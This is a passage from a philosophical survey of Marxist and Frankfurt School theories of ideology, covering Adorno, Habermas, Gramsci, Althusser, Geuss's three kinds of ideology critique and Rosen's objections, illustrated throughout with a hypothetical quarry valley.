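Horkheimer also gave up Lukács's view that the workers' standpoint is privileged. In *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1937) he wrote that even the situation of the proletariat is "no guarantee of correct knowledge", because its members have divided interests and see a distorted surface like everyone else. According to Roberts, the critical theorist now works between what people accept and what is acceptable, trying to reduce the tension between his own insight and the oppressed humanity he serves. Without the workers' standpoint or Mannheim's intellectuals to justify that insight, Horkheimer appealed to an interest in a rational society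 that he thought was present in human work itself, though most people failed to see it clearly. This is Lukács's imputed consciousness, extended from the workers to humanity.

In a 1953 essay on the sociology of knowledge, Horkheimer's colleague Theodor Adorno complained that Mannheim called everything into question and criticised nothing. He said that the supposedly free-floating intellectuals were rooted in the same society that needed changing, and that Mannheim's neutral vocabulary made real conflicts between groups sound like differences in perspective.

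Adorno described ideology as socially necessary false consciousness. "Necessary" excludes simple lies and private mistakes, because it means that a society produces the illusion in its ordinary workings, as the wage contract produces the impression of a fair exchange. But "necessary" could also mean that the society needs the illusion to survive, which is a much stronger claim, and Adorno's formula makes it easy to confuse the two. A market may regularly mislead people about wages even though it would carry on if they understood them perfectly. The first claim requires an account of how the illusion arises, while the second requires evidence about what would happen without it.

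Adorno's account of what makes ideology false is more original. In an essay on cultural criticism written in 1949, he argued that an ideology need not be untrue in itself, but that its claim to match reality is untrue. Liberal societies profess freedom, equality and just exchange. Adorno thought these ideals worth keeping, and saw the ideology in the belief that society has already achieved them. The critic can therefore judge a society by the ideals it professes and show how far it falls short, a procedure known as *immanent critique*. Suppose the contracts in the valley begin by stating that two free parties have agreed on a wage. A critic can point out that one party owns the other's house and that there is no other employer within a day's walk. She is applying a standard the owner accepted by signing the contract.

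Immanent critique can thus discredit a claim without discrediting the value behind it, and in this example it even depends on the value. This partly answers the question of what a critic should do with freedom and equality once Marx has explained their rise under the bourgeoisie. She can keep them and ask for more of both, but she cannot show by this method that they deserve to be kept. People who ignore an ideal their society has professed are inconsistent, but they could also become consistent by dropping the ideal.

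The method also fails where rulers profess few values that critics could hold them to. If the valley's only official value is obedience, the valley lives up to its values as long as people obey. Adorno saw this difficulty in National Socialism, whose slogans he considered too crude to refute. He thought critics could only ask whom the slogans benefited and what force stood behind them. He and Horkheimer had already argued in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written in American exile in the 1940s, that mass entertainment was replacing arguments for the existing order with endless pictures of it. If so, critics would find fewer broken promises to point to.

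### Habermas: the patient and the discussion

Jürgen Habermas, who had been Adorno's assistant, wanted critical theory to state its standard openly and defend it. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968) he argued that different kinds of inquiry serve different human interests. Natural science serves an interest in controlling things, and the interpretation of texts and traditions serves an interest in understanding one another. Critique serves an interest in freeing people from constraints they do not recognise, and he took psychoanalysis as its model.

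On his reading of Freud, a patient has a wish that she once could not admit, and she has shut it out of the language she uses with others and herself. It returns as a symptom, such as a compulsion to wash her hands, which she can neither explain nor stop. The analyst proposes a story about how the symptom arose. If she recognises her own life in the story, the symptom can lose its power over her, which depended on her not understanding it. The test of the story is whether she can go on to understand and live her life differently. Her accepting or rejecting it does not settle the matter, since she may accept it only to please the analyst or reject it because she is resisting.

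Habermas treated ideology as a similar disturbance in a whole society. Institutions require people to give up some of their wishes, and shared beliefs make the sacrifice look unavoidable or right. If such a belief works only because people do not know why they hold it, learning the reason should weaken the belief as well as raise suspicion about it. Geuss later based one of his tests for beliefs on this idea.

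The comparison with psychoanalysis assumes a hidden cause that stops working once people see it. Some beliefs about obedience may be like that, but the quarryman who stops believing his schoolbook still has to pay rent. Habermas accepted that insight alone does not remove outside force. The comparison also assumes that somebody can act as the doctor. The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer objected in 1967 that a patient chooses to see an analyst and agrees to the treatment, whereas a critic who treats his fellow citizens as patients has no such permission. In 1971 Habermas answered that a process of enlightenment can have only participants, so the people the critic addresses must be free to reject his account. This protects them from the critic but leaves him with little to say when they do reject it, especially since in psychoanalysis a refusal may be part of the illness.

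In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas observed that modern governments manage their economies, so people can no longer treat prices and unemployment as natural events beyond anyone's control. If a ministry sets the price of slate, the quarrymen can ask it for reasons. States therefore need more legitimation than before, and Habermas thought they might not get enough.

Habermas then needed a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. He argued that a norm carries a claim to be right, and that people can ask for that claim to be justified. So the critic imagines a discussion open to everyone the norm affects. The participants know the facts about their society, including the limits on its resources. Nobody can threaten or pressure anyone else, and everyone wants only to find the right answer. If they would agree to the norm, it expresses a *generalisable interest*, one that all of them can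 share.

Some conflicts of interest can't be resolved by discussion. A quarry owner wants to pay his men less, and they want to earn more. Habermas thought the two sides could then compromise, but only if they had roughly equal power, which they don't have in a valley with one employer. He most wanted to expose cases in which people share an interest but existing arrangements keep it from being raised, which he called the suppression of generalisable interests. Suppose that rock dust is ruining the lungs of everyone in the valley, including the owner's children, and that custom forbids discussing how the quarry is run. The critic can ask what rule they would all accept if they could discuss it freely, and compare it with the rule they have.

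This test no longer depends on where a norm came from. A free discussion might approve a rule that the owner's grandfather introduced for selfish reasons, and might reject one with an innocent history. In a sense this solved the problem of the genetic fallacy, though Habermas still expected distorted communication to explain why bad norms last.

This approach requires new assumptions. Habermas supposes that moral claims can be right or wrong much as statements of fact can be true or false, and that people freed from pressure would tend to agree. Someone who thinks that values differ for reasons other than pressure will expect many free discussions to end in deadlock. The critic also has to predict the result of a discussion that has never taken place. Habermas admitted that she can only act as an advocate, offering a hypothesis that the people concerned would have to confirm. Her position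 is better than that of Lukács's party, because an actual discussion could prove her wrong. But nobody can hold that discussion in the obedient valley, where she would most want it.

### Gramsci and Althusser

Not all Marxists took ideology to be a mistake. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist whom Mussolini's government imprisoned in 1926, developed his views in his prison notebooks. Marx's 1859 preface refers to the ideological forms in which people become conscious of conflict, and Gramsci's translation turned these forms into the "terrain" on which people become conscious of it. For Gramsci, this terrain consisted of lasting institutions where groups compete to lead, such as schools, churches, newspapers and parties. A dominant class has *hegemony* if it can win the consent of others, or at least their resignation. According to Roberts, it does so by providing fairly steady material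 gains, or seeming to, and by buying the support of groups that might otherwise stand aside. A quarryman who backs the owner because the owner mends the workers' roofs is not necessarily deceived. The owner's opponents would do better to build a union that mends roofs than to correct the quarryman's beliefs.

In a 1970 essay, the French philosopher Louis Althusser asked how a capitalist society keeps supplying itself with people to fill its positions. He answered that institutions such as schools, families and churches address people as certain kinds of person, and that people recognise themselves in the address. He called this *interpellation*, and gave the example of a passer-by who turns round when a policeman shouts in the street, taking himself to be the one the policeman means. A man who begins a sentence with "As a quarryman, I..." has answered such a call, whatever he goes on to say.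 Althusser thought that every society needs interpellation, so nobody could live without ideology, and exposing an error would not end it. But if all social identities are formed this way, being formed this way cannot be what is wrong with any of them. Many readers also thought he had reduced people to parts that a system produces to maintain itself, and Rosen later accused both him and Habermas of assuming that society maintains itself. The sociologist Göran Therborn tried to repair the theory by pointing out that people receive many competing calls. For example, the owner's picture of the quarrymen may differ greatly from their picture of themselves.

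### Does the Frankfurt School descend from Lukács?

In 2024 Roberts argued that Marxists had wrongly favoured the tradition that runs from Lenin through Lukács to Frankfurt over that of Gramsci, Althusser and Therborn. On his account, Lukács turned Lenin's practical advice into a theory of what workers ought to think, Horkheimer and his colleagues extended the theory from workers to everyone, and Habermas completed it by measuring all norms against an imaginary conversation. Roberts thinks this leads back to the belief of Marx's German opponents that people must first change their minds and that their freedom will follow. He prefers the second tradition because it leads researchers to ask who can do what to whom, and what is lost when they do.

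The philosopher Jensen Suther, in *Marxism as Idealism?*, replies that Roberts reads Habermas's later theory back into Adorno and Horkheimer. He also calls the ideal conversation the wrong model for Lukács. In Lukács, he says, workers want something, such as a fair day's wage for a fair day's work, and find that they cannot get it under capitalism, so their own demand, rather than a comparison of their lives with an ideal that a philosopher has constructed, leads them beyond it. On this reading, class consciousness is the worker's knowledge of what his own interest in freedom requires. Roberts accuses Lukács of asking revolutionaries to sacrifice their interests to freedom. Suther answers that Lukács wanted the conflict between immediate interests and the final goal to be overcome from within.

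Suther's account of Adorno is more convincing than Roberts's. Immanent critique judges a society by the promises it has made, and a critic can practise it without a view about what people would agree to in perfect conditions. Roberts's account fits Horkheimer better, since Horkheimer's 1937 essay appeals to an idea of a rational society that most people have not grasped. Roberts says that his history falls far short of a demonstration and that critical theory was more varied than his outline suggests.

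Suther's defence of Lukács is less secure, because his example depends on Marx's claim that a fair wage is impossible under capitalism. If the claim is true, workers who pursue fair wages will keep failing to get them, and may learn why from the experience. If it is false, some of them will get a fair wage and be satisfied. Suther could say that they are still unfree because they have to sell their labour to live, and he thinks freedom is the highest end people have. Roberts thinks people want freedom from domination so that they can pursue their other plans. On his view, a contented worker with a good contract and a strong union may have most of what he needed freedom for.

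## Geuss's three ways of criticising an ideology, 1981

Lukács, Adorno and Habermas did not all mean the same thing when they called a way of thinking false. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss tried to distinguish the possible meanings and find which of them give a person a reason to change their mind.

When Geuss wrote his 1981 book, many people thought the concept of ideology was worthless. He recalled in *Professor Benhabib and Jürgen Habermas* (2019) that he had believed they were confusing several senses of the word, and that he had hoped to rehabilitate the concept. Several careful philosophers, including Richard Rorty, thought he was trying to discredit it, and partly for that reason he considers the book a failure by his own standards.

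### Description, praise and accusation

In its broadest descriptive sense, an ideology includes a group's beliefs and concepts as well as its motives, tastes, works of art, rituals and gestures. Geuss points out that a ritual can stay the same while the beliefs around it change. Peasants in the Abruzzi in 1600 and English Catholics in Toronto in 1950 shared the ritual of baptism, but they are very unlikely to have thought the same things about it. Founder's Day in the valley may be similar. A visitor who recorded only the procession would miss that the grandfathers came because they were grateful for work, while their grandsons come for the beer.

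Geuss also distinguishes what a belief is about from what it influences. The sermon in the valley's chapel is about patience and heaven, but if the men remember it during the wage talks and settle early, it affects their wages. A critic who looks for economic ideology only in statements about money will miss the sermon.

An ideology in the positive sense is worth having. In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, Gilabert describes it as the ideas of people who want to change a bad social order. Lenin used the word in roughly this way when he wrote of socialist ideology.

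Geuss is mainly interested in the pejorative sense, in which an ideology is a delusion that people have about themselves, their society or their interests. He applies the word to a *form of consciousness*, a connected set of beliefs, attitudes and habits, and asks what could make such a set false. It can be criticised on *epistemic* grounds, for faults in the beliefs as beliefs, on *functional* grounds, for what the beliefs do, or on *genetic* grounds, for how people came to hold them.

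### Faults in the belief itself

Geuss lists several epistemic faults, most of which involve mistaking one kind of belief for another. Suppose the valley's schoolbook prints "a workman owes his master obedience" between the height of the mountain and the date of the first railway, so that the children learn it as another fact. Someone who thinks value judgements need a different kind of support from statements of fact can object to this without deciding whether obedience is good.

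People may also mistake something social for something natural, as the quarrymen do when they think of the price of slate the way they think of the weather. Or they may mistake the interest of one part of a group for the interest of the whole group. The newspaper encourages this when it prints that whatever is good for the quarry is good for the valley.

Geuss's last example is the self-fulfilling belief. A quarry owner thinks that quarrymen can't manage money, so he never lets one near the accounts, and after forty years none of them can. Geuss sees nothing wrong with holding such a belief if one knows that it is self-fulfilling. The owner goes wrong when he uses the men's ignorance to justify keeping the accounts to himself, as if he had merely discovered it. Because his belief is now accurate, a critic who only checked it against the facts would miss that it misleads about why the men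 can't manage money.

Epistemic faults alone don't show that a belief serves anyone. If the quarrymen bought the quarry and ran it as a cooperative, they would still sell slate on the same market and might still think of its price as a natural fact, like the weather, but no separate owner would gain from their mistake.

### What the belief does

In a functional criticism, the critic usually argues that a belief supports domination. Geuss distinguishes two ways a belief can do this. It can justify an order, as "his rule is fair" does, and whatever justifies an order tends to support it. A belief can also support an order without justifying it. If the quarrymen believe that the owner would evict anyone who strikes and would defeat the strike, they will probably not strike. That belief may be true, but it does not show that he deserves to win.

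A reviewer of Geuss's book in The New York Review of Books (1982) adds that beliefs can uphold an unjust arrangement by drawing attention away from it, and suggests that the British monarchy might work like this. In the valley, the brass band contest might have the same effect. Men who argue all spring about the contest instead of the rent need not believe anything false about the contest.

The claim that a belief stabilises an order is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the belief helps to keep the order going or that it succeeds in doing so. Geuss notes that even if the belief succeeds, the order may not need it, because another belief might have done as well. The order may also rest on more than belief, and the quarry owner would still have the houses if the quarrymen stopped thinking the rent was fair.

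Even if the belief does help to keep the owner in power, the critic still has to say why that is bad. Geuss shows how hard this is by trying out successive definitions of *Herrschaft*, the German word for domination that Habermas uses. If domination is the power to frustrate what people want, every society needs some of it, for example to stop people smoking near stored gunpowder. If it is power that people accept because they think it rightful, they may be correct that it is. If it is unequal power, Marxists themselves hold that some societies could not have survived without it. Geuss imagines a poor society that depends on large irrigation works, which it can maintain only if priests have far more power than peasants.

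He therefore considers *surplus* domination, meaning more domination than a society needs to maintain itself. This looks like a real objection, but to apply it to the valley the critic needs evidence that people could quarry slate there without one man owning the school, the newspaper and all the houses. Even then, Geuss asks whether surplus domination is always illegitimate, and why. Geoffrey Hawthorn, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in 1981, concludes that functional criticism can't succeed without a theory of people's legitimate interests, and that it depends on the other two kinds of criticism.

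People can want to be rid of a belief because it is harmful, nasty or insensitive without thinking it is a delusion. Geuss suggests that a harmful belief counts as a delusion if people keep it only because they do not know what it does. If a quarryman would give up the lesson on gratitude once he learned what it had cost him in wages, he keeps it only out of ignorance, so it counts as a delusion. If he knows the cost and stays grateful, the critic may think him foolish but can't call him deluded on this ground.

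### Where the belief came from

Genetic criticism looks at the causes of a belief, as Engels did, or at the social position it expresses, as Mannheim did. Geuss thinks an unsavoury history is a reason to examine a belief more carefully than usual but not, by itself, a reason to reject it. If an outlook suits only the class that produced it, other people may have no use for it, but they can usually find that out without knowing its history. When the owner's grandfather advised everyone to keep a second house in town, the quarrymen could tell that the advice was no use to them without knowing anything about his life.

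A critic can still use a bad origin as a clue to what to look for. If the schoolbook came from the owner's office, she can expect it to present his interest as everybody's. But she has to read the book to check, and if she is right, her objection is to its contents.

Geuss finds a more promising version in the Frankfurt School's comparison with psychoanalysis, where an ideology is a belief that people accept from motives they *could not* acknowledge. To explain "could not", he first describes a case that doesn't qualify. A man forms a habit of doing good because it flatters his vanity. If he discovers this, he may lose some of his enthusiasm, but he can still see that the habit is a good one. If the habit were ideological, he would see that he had no reason to continue once he recognised his motive.

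A quarryman might obey his foreman out of fear. He would despise himself for that, so he has come to believe that obedience is noble. The belief protects his self-respect only while he does not notice the fear. Once he does, he may still decide it is safer to obey, but his fear gives him no reason to think obedience is noble.

Hawthorn thinks that genetic criticisms of this sort rarely succeed. He allows one possible exception, Nietzsche's claim that Christianity grew out of hatred, envy and weakness, motives Christians reject. Geuss also wonders whether the hidden motive is ever a person's only one. This is a serious limit, since the quarryman may also have a good reason, such as having seen a man die because he ignored the order to stand clear.

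### Whether a critic needs all three

Geuss says that a theory of ideology should make clear which kind of criticism is basic to it, and that interesting theories connect at least two of the three kinds. He does not say that every ideology must be faulty in all three ways.

Gilabert uses only two of Geuss's three criticisms. On his definition, ideological attitudes involve false or misleading views and help to stabilise a bad social order. He leaves out their origin because the doctrine that some races are inferior deserves to be called ideological wherever it came from, and its origin is often hard to establish. For Buchanan and Levinson, an epistemic critique concerns how people form, spread and accept beliefs, which includes much of what Geuss treats as origin.

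Gilabert's definition is easier to use, since a critic can apply it without the owner's letters. But it leaves her with two findings that do not support each other. She shows from the ledgers that the quarry can pay more, and from the owner's profits that he benefits if nobody believes this. A quarryman deciding what to believe about wages needs only the ledgers.

The owner's letter to his editor would connect the two findings by showing that the men heard the claim only because it was useful to him. But the letter stops mattering once someone checks the ledgers, so this kind of connection matters most for beliefs that can't be checked against records, especially values.

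### Reflective unacceptability

Geuss finds the best version of this connection in Habermas and calls it *reflective unacceptability*. A belief is reflectively unacceptable if people could have acquired it only under coercion and would give it up if they learned this. In Geuss's account, people also have views, perhaps unstated, about the right way to acquire beliefs. The critic shows them that they acquired one of their beliefs in a way they themselves consider wrong.

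Suppose the quarrymen have a burial club and elect its treasurer by secret ballot, because men voted as their creditors wanted when the vote was by show of hands. They already think, then, that an opinion given in front of a creditor does not count for much. The critic can remind them of the ballot and then show them how they learned that obedience is a virtue, by listing the schoolmasters the owner dismissed and the families he evicted for insolence. She is asking them to apply the test they made for the burial club, so she doesn't have to tell them that obedience is wrong or bring in a standard from outside the valley. Bernard Williams later proposed a related test for power that produces its own justification.

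She can also criticise a value this way without claiming that values can be false. As The New York Review of Books explains Habermas's view, people are wrong first about how they acquired their convictions, and then in believing that these are suitable convictions to hold. A quarryman who thinks he learned to value obedience in a proper way can be mistaken about that, even if values themselves cannot be true or false.

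The critic avoids the genetic fallacy by claiming that the men could have learned to defer to their landlord over the rent only under pressure, not just that they did. They learned to obey orders during blasting under the same pressure, but free people would adopt that rule too, so its origin doesn't count against it. To support her claim, the critic needs a comparison. If the quarrymen in the next valley, who have a union and can say what they like, also defer to their landlord, her claim is probably wrong.

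The critic must also say what she means by coercion. According to The New York Review of Books, Habermas thinks people are coerced if they never freely debated whether to accept their economic system. This might not trouble a quarryman who knows he learned his values from his mother and thinks that is where decent people learn them. He might be more troubled to hear that she taught him to keep quiet because the owner had evicted the family next door over a boy who answered back.

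### Whose standards?

The quarryman's reply raises the question of whether the standards for acquiring beliefs are the same everywhere. Habermas thought they were. He argued that anyone who speaks anticipates a free discussion between equals, and so is already committed to judging beliefs by what the participants in such a discussion would approve. If so, a critic can apply reflective unacceptability to any society, including one whose members have never heard of free discussion.

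Geuss does not believe this claim. According to the London Review of Books, he finds it hard to attribute this commitment to "pre-dynastic Egyptians, ninth-century French serfs and early 20th-century Yanomamö tribesmen". He also questions why Habermas needed such an ambitious argument. Habermas feared that if moral beliefs were not a kind of knowledge, they would be arbitrary preferences. Geuss answers that a very hungry man's decision to eat is not arbitrary, but that this does not make eating a form of knowledge.

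Geuss found a more modest alternative in Adorno. He reads Adorno as holding that people's standards for judging beliefs, like their ideas of a good life, belong to a particular society at a particular time. The critic, as in immanent critique, appeals only to standards that the people she addresses already hold, and makes no claim about other people, such as the Egyptians. In 2019 Geuss still preferred Adorno on this point. Habermas uses the word "transcendental" to claim that the conditions he describes are necessary and universal. Geuss repeated what his colleague Konrad Cramer had told him in about 1971, that striking the word out of Habermas's work would make many false statements true but leave the result philosophically trivial.

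She is therefore stuck if the quarrymen all sincerely hold that masters should decide what their men believe, whereas Habermas would say they were committed to a better standard without knowing it. But people's standards are seldom so uniform. Even the obedient valley has a burial club, and she can start from its standards.

### What people would want

Geuss also gives an account of *real interests*, since a critical theory aims to help people find out what theirs are. Gilabert describes two tests from the book. By the test of perfect knowledge, a person's real interests are the ones he would form if he knew all the relevant facts about the world and what would satisfy him. A quarryman who longs to be a foreman but would hate giving orders to his friends lacks the second kind of knowledge. By the test of optimal conditions, a person's real interests are the ones he would form if he were free,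 meaning not deprived, not coerced and correctly informed. The tests may give the same results if people can learn what satisfies them only when they are free.

One objection is that a well-informed person might still form monstrous interests, such as a desire to dominate others. Geuss thinks this confuses ideology critique with moralising. The critic asks what a well-informed person would want, and some people would want bad things.

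The test of optimal conditions may seem useless, since nobody can tell a man who struggles to pay his rent what he would want if he had never had to worry about it. Geuss replies that people in bad conditions can often still imagine better ones. The critic can also compare conditions that have actually existed. When a second quarry in the valley forced the owners to compete for men, the quarrymen may have started asking who decides where to dig. If they stopped when it closed, the critic has some evidence of what they would want with a little more freedom, but not with a great deal more.

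People often object that anyone who talks about other people's real interests is claiming to know better than they do what is good for them. The New York Review of Books defends Geuss against this objection on the grounds that people have needs they do not know about, which is why they go to doctors. In Geuss's example, a man who spends all his waking hours drinking gin is doing what he wants and harming himself, and a sympathetic observer who tells him so does nothing objectionable. But the gin drinker may sober up and agree, while a quarryman who fights the owner and loses his house can't easily find out whether he would have preferred the life he would have had without the fight.

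Gilabert's own objection is that the tests may identify which interests are real without explaining what makes them real. He thinks that some things, such as control over one's own work, are good for people whether or not they want them. Geuss leaves more to the people concerned, and in 2019 he objected to being read as saying that real interests exist independently of the agents who construct them. If a free and informed quarryman did not want a say in where the men dig, Gilabert could still think that he was missing something good, but by Geuss's tests the quarryman would have no real interest in it. A critic who follows Gilabert therefore has to defend her list of goods to the quarrymen, while one who follows Geuss must be prepared to learn that they do not want what she expected.

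### Confirming a critical theory

A critical theory makes factual claims, for instance about who owns the newspaper and what the owner wrote to its editor, which the critic can support with ordinary evidence. It also includes the claim that people hold some of their beliefs only because they are unfree, and would drop them if they understood this. A theory in geology needs only evidence, but Geuss holds that a critical theory also needs the free agreement of the people it is about.

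The people concerned therefore have a kind of veto, which Lukács's theory did not give workers. If the quarrymen learn everything the critic knows, can speak without risk, and still think they owe the owner obedience, then the critic is wrong about them.

Their agreement can't replace the evidence, though. Suppose a rumour that the owner's grandfather forged the deeds to the quarry leads the men to form a union. They win better wages, feel freer and believe the rumour more firmly than ever, although somebody made it up. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* notes that Geuss saw some tension between a critical theory's commitments to evidence and to freeing people.

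The men may also agree with the critic only because they were taught the theory. Suppose the critic holds a weekly class all winter, and by spring the men who attend agree that they used to be unfree. They may have discovered this, or they may have learned to repeat it, as they once learned to repeat the schoolbook. Geuss gave another reason for caution in a 2019 essay for The Point, where he wrote that discussion "is not neutral, but changes the situation". He was writing about Brexit, and observed that people who have taken a public position do not like to admit a mistake. Similarly, a quarryman who has told his neighbours that he was deceived will find it hard to take that back.

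All persuasion influences people, so influence alone can't discredit their agreement. The critic can ask the same questions about her own class that she asked about the school. She should find out whether men who doubted her kept their friends and their places in the union, and whether men who gained the same freedom without attending the class came to the same view. If only her pupils agree with her, the class is the more likely explanation for their agreement.

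But somebody has to decide when the men are free enough for their answer to count, and the critic defines coercion by her own theory. If the men reject that theory, she can always reply that they are not free yet, which leaves her as safe from refutation as Lukács was. She can avoid this only by stating beforehand what conditions would make them free enough, such as secure leases and a second newspaper on sale, and accepting their answer when those conditions hold.

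The New York Review of Books reviewer thought Geuss's book exceptionally original and its chapter on real interests superb. The reviewer also suggested that a person might have good reasons to do something even if, after the fullest reflection, they still had no desire to do it, a possibility Geuss had not considered.

The reviewer's main doubts concern Habermas, especially his claim that people free themselves by seeing through their beliefs. Even after one person sees through an institution, some of his neighbours may really benefit from it and support it without false consciousness, as the valley's shopkeeper might if the owner pays his bills on time. A long-accepted institution can also continue after everyone has stopped believing in it. Perhaps nobody in the valley, including the owner, still thinks that Founder's Day celebrates anything, but the foreman continues to record who attends.

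## Rosen's case against the theory of ideology, 1996, and the replies

The claim that a belief helps keep owners in power is weaker than the claim that people hold it because it does so. Around 1980 two sympathetic readers of Marx, the philosopher G. A. Cohen and the social theorist Jon Elster, argued over whether anyone may make the stronger claim without knowing how the effect sustains the belief. Michael Rosen's *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996) drew on their dispute to argue against the theory of ideology as a whole.

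### Cohen, Elster and the missing mechanism

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), Cohen argued that Marx's central claims make sense only as functional explanations. On his reading, a society has the property relations it has because they help its productive powers to grow.

Explaining a practice by the interests it serves seems to put the effect before the cause. If a schoolmaster's lesson on gratitude in September keeps the quarrymen quiet at the January wage talks, nothing that happens in January can explain why he taught it. Cohen agreed that effects cannot explain their causes. He proposed that the lesson is explained by the fact, already true in September, that such a lesson *would* keep the men quiet.

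Cohen also thought that people could know such an explanation was true before they knew how it worked. Someone can say correctly that giraffes developed long necks because long necks help them to feed, without knowing how that usefulness produced the necks. To support such a claim, Cohen would look for parallel cases. If the lesson on gratitude turns up in valleys where it would help an owner, and is missing where it would not, that is evidence for the explanation even if nobody has found any letters.

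Functional explanation soon drew doubts. In an exchange of letters with the philosopher Peter Singer, Cohen noted that Singer's worries about it also filled much of a review by Elster, due out in 1980. Elster wanted to see a feedback loop, in which the benefit of a practice helps to keep the practice going. He granted that competition between firms can provide one. A quarry that stumbles on a cheaper way of splitting slate makes more money and survives while its rivals close. After some years most quarries split slate that way, even if none of their managers knows why it pays.

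Elster thought most Marxist claims lacked this kind of support and were too easy to make without it, because no law could count against the theory. If a law benefits one capitalist, a Marxist can explain it by his interest. If it costs him money, it may serve capitalists as a class, and if it costs the whole class money, it may help the system look legitimate.

Cohen's parallel cases can also mislead. In *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), seminar notes in which the sociologist Erik Olin Wright answers his students' comments on Cohen and Elster, one student who doubted Cohen's method recalled a cereal advertisement reporting that children who eat breakfast do better at school. She pointed out that social class explained the result. Similarly, the valleys that teach gratitude may be the ones a strict church settled, and the church may have taught gratitude long before anyone sold slate.

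Despite their quarrel, Cohen and Elster both looked for the mechanisms of historical change in the rational behaviour of individuals, according to Roemer (1986) in *Analytical Marxism*. They disagreed about whether someone must understand those mechanisms before he can count an event as explained. Cohen conceded that Marxists had not yet described the mechanisms behind their functional claims at all well. Justin Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms is the better defence of functional explanation, although Elster did not think so. If Schwartz is right, Marxists should welcome the demand and look for the feedback loops behind their functional claims.

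### "Necessary", "false" and "consciousness"

Rosen takes his definition of ideology from Adorno's formula, necessary false consciousness, and explains it a word at a time.

For Rosen, false consciousness is ideological if it helps to sustain a social order and exists because it does so. This removes the ambiguity in Adorno's formula, since it means that a society produces the illusion because it needs it. Having a cause does not make a belief *necessary* in Rosen's sense, since everything has causes. A connection with politics is not enough either. The old belief that comets foretold disaster affected politics a good deal, but that does not make it ideological. If a stingy government underfunds research into cattle disease, the resulting ignorance has a political cause but is not ideology.

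This leaves out deliberate deception. In the classical theory, as Rosen presents it, the ruled accept their rulers because of something in the structure of society, not because the rulers have tricked them. The quarry owner's letter to his editor therefore falls outside the theory, even though it is the most damaging document a critic could find in the valley. The forty years in which quarrelsome families lost their houses come closer to fitting it, provided the owner wanted only his rent and a quiet life and never thought about what the remaining children would believe.

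Rosen asks whether the theory of ideology can explain anything that ordinary motives cannot. His target may seem unfairly narrow, since many people who talk about ideology have propaganda in mind, but explaining why an editor lies doesn't require a theory of society.

For Rosen, the *false* in false consciousness covers more than factual error. It includes true beliefs held for the wrong reasons, as in his example of people who put the sun at the centre because it stands for their king. He warns, however, that such tidy examples are not the important ones. He thinks ideology, if it exists, consists mostly of values, forms of culture, or even the kind of self that people take themselves to be. These cannot be factually mistaken, so he judges them by people's interests instead.

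Rosen also describes the standard as what it would be good, right or proper for people to think, feel or be. He treats this as the same test as the one about people's interests, but it is wider. A quarryman who helps to evict his neighbour and feels no shame may be serving his own interests very well. Something is still wrong with his feelings, but only the wider test detects it, and to apply that test a critic needs a morality as well as an account of interests.

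Rosen uses *consciousness* to cover everything from vague attitudes to finished theories, and unconscious beliefs too, if such things exist. Some writers restrict ideology to stories that justify an order and claim to be true, which would mean that a painting could never be ideological. Rosen prefers to settle that by argument rather than by definition. He made his definition as broad as he could here because he meant to criticise the theory and did not want to exclude cases in advance. He finds it more plausible that the oppressed lack a shared awareness of what they have in common than that everybody recites the same creed. In the valley, each man might think his own rent too high and blame his own poor bargaining.

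### Two objections Rosen rejects

Some postmodern writers doubt that statements are true because they match a single real world. If they are right, it may seem that nobody's consciousness can be called false. Rosen finds their arguments inconclusive, but he thinks they would do the theory of ideology little harm even if they succeeded. Richard Rorty, who shared these doubts, still thought it true that Paris is south of London and false that it is south of Rome. He disputed only the usual account of what makes such statements true. A critic can therefore accept Rorty's view and still say that the newspaper has printed the wrong profits.

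The other objection is that a critic must claim a privileged standpoint from which she sees what everyone else misses. Rosen traces this to an argument he finds in Lukács and Habermas. On this argument, people understand the world only through concepts that grow out of group interests, so only someone who has overcome partial interests can think objectively. Lukács thought the workers were in that position. A critic who no longer believes this seems to have no right to correct other people.

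Rosen responds by rejecting the idea that concepts are like spectacles that distort everything and that their wearers can never inspect. If concepts are not like this, the critic needs no special standpoint, though she also has no guarantee of being right. She still claims to know better than someone else in some respect. Rosen's best argument that she is entitled to do so is that people constantly make such judgements about themselves, when they decide that they were wrong to think or feel as they did.

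The comparison only partly works, because a man who decides that he was wrong last year has changed his mind, while the quarryman whom the critic corrects still disagrees with her. Rosen accepts that the critic owes the quarryman a justification, so she has to argue her case with no more authority than anyone who disagrees with a neighbour.

### Do societies produce the beliefs they need?

Rosen has little objection to the idea that people can be deluded about their situation, but he disputes the claim that societies produce the delusions they need. Herzog (1997), in *Review of On Voluntary Servitude*, reports that in Rosen's view not even Cohen and his colleagues could restate that claim to meet ordinary scientific standards.

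Rosen begins from Cohen's remark that functional explanations treat the thing they explain as part of something that maintains itself. An owl eats a mouse because eating helps it survive, and this explanation is enough because an owl plainly does maintain itself. A species does not maintain itself in this way, because it is only a collection of individual animals. People can still say that giraffes have long necks because long necks are useful, since a further explanation is available in terms of individuals. Giraffes that could reach more leaves left more offspring, who inherited their long necks. Cohen called this kind of account an "elaborating explanation".

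A theorist of ideology has to decide whether a society is like the owl or the species. If it is like the owl, she needs no further explanation, but she has to persuade people that a society is a single thing that maintains itself. If it is like the species, she has to explain how the actions of individual people produce a society with the beliefs it needs.

Cohen took the second view, and analytical Marxists tended to dismiss the first as unscientific. Rosen, by contrast, would accept society as a basic, self-maintaining thing if doing so led to good explanations that nobody could reach with fewer assumptions. He finds that it doesn't, because it is not clear that societies usually produce the beliefs they need to survive. The French monarchy, for example, needed loyal subjects in 1789 and did not get enough of them. He objects to the second view because Marxists have no counterpart to natural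 selection.

A defender might suggest that societies whose members resent them tend to fall apart or lose wars, so that mostly those with loyal members remain. Wright briefly mentions group selection as a possibility. But natural selection works on large populations over many generations, and offspring resemble their parents. Societies are few, they often borrow from one another, and a conqueror may leave the beliefs of the conquered alone. At best, such a process would make the members of surviving societies more loyal on average, which would not explain why the men in this valley think as they do.

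Rosen suspects that Marxists often skip the evidence and argue as follows:

1. Contemporary societies are capitalist, therefore exploitative, and therefore oppressive.
2. Their members accept them.
3. So the members must suffer from false consciousness.
4. This false consciousness is no accident, but a product of the societies themselves.

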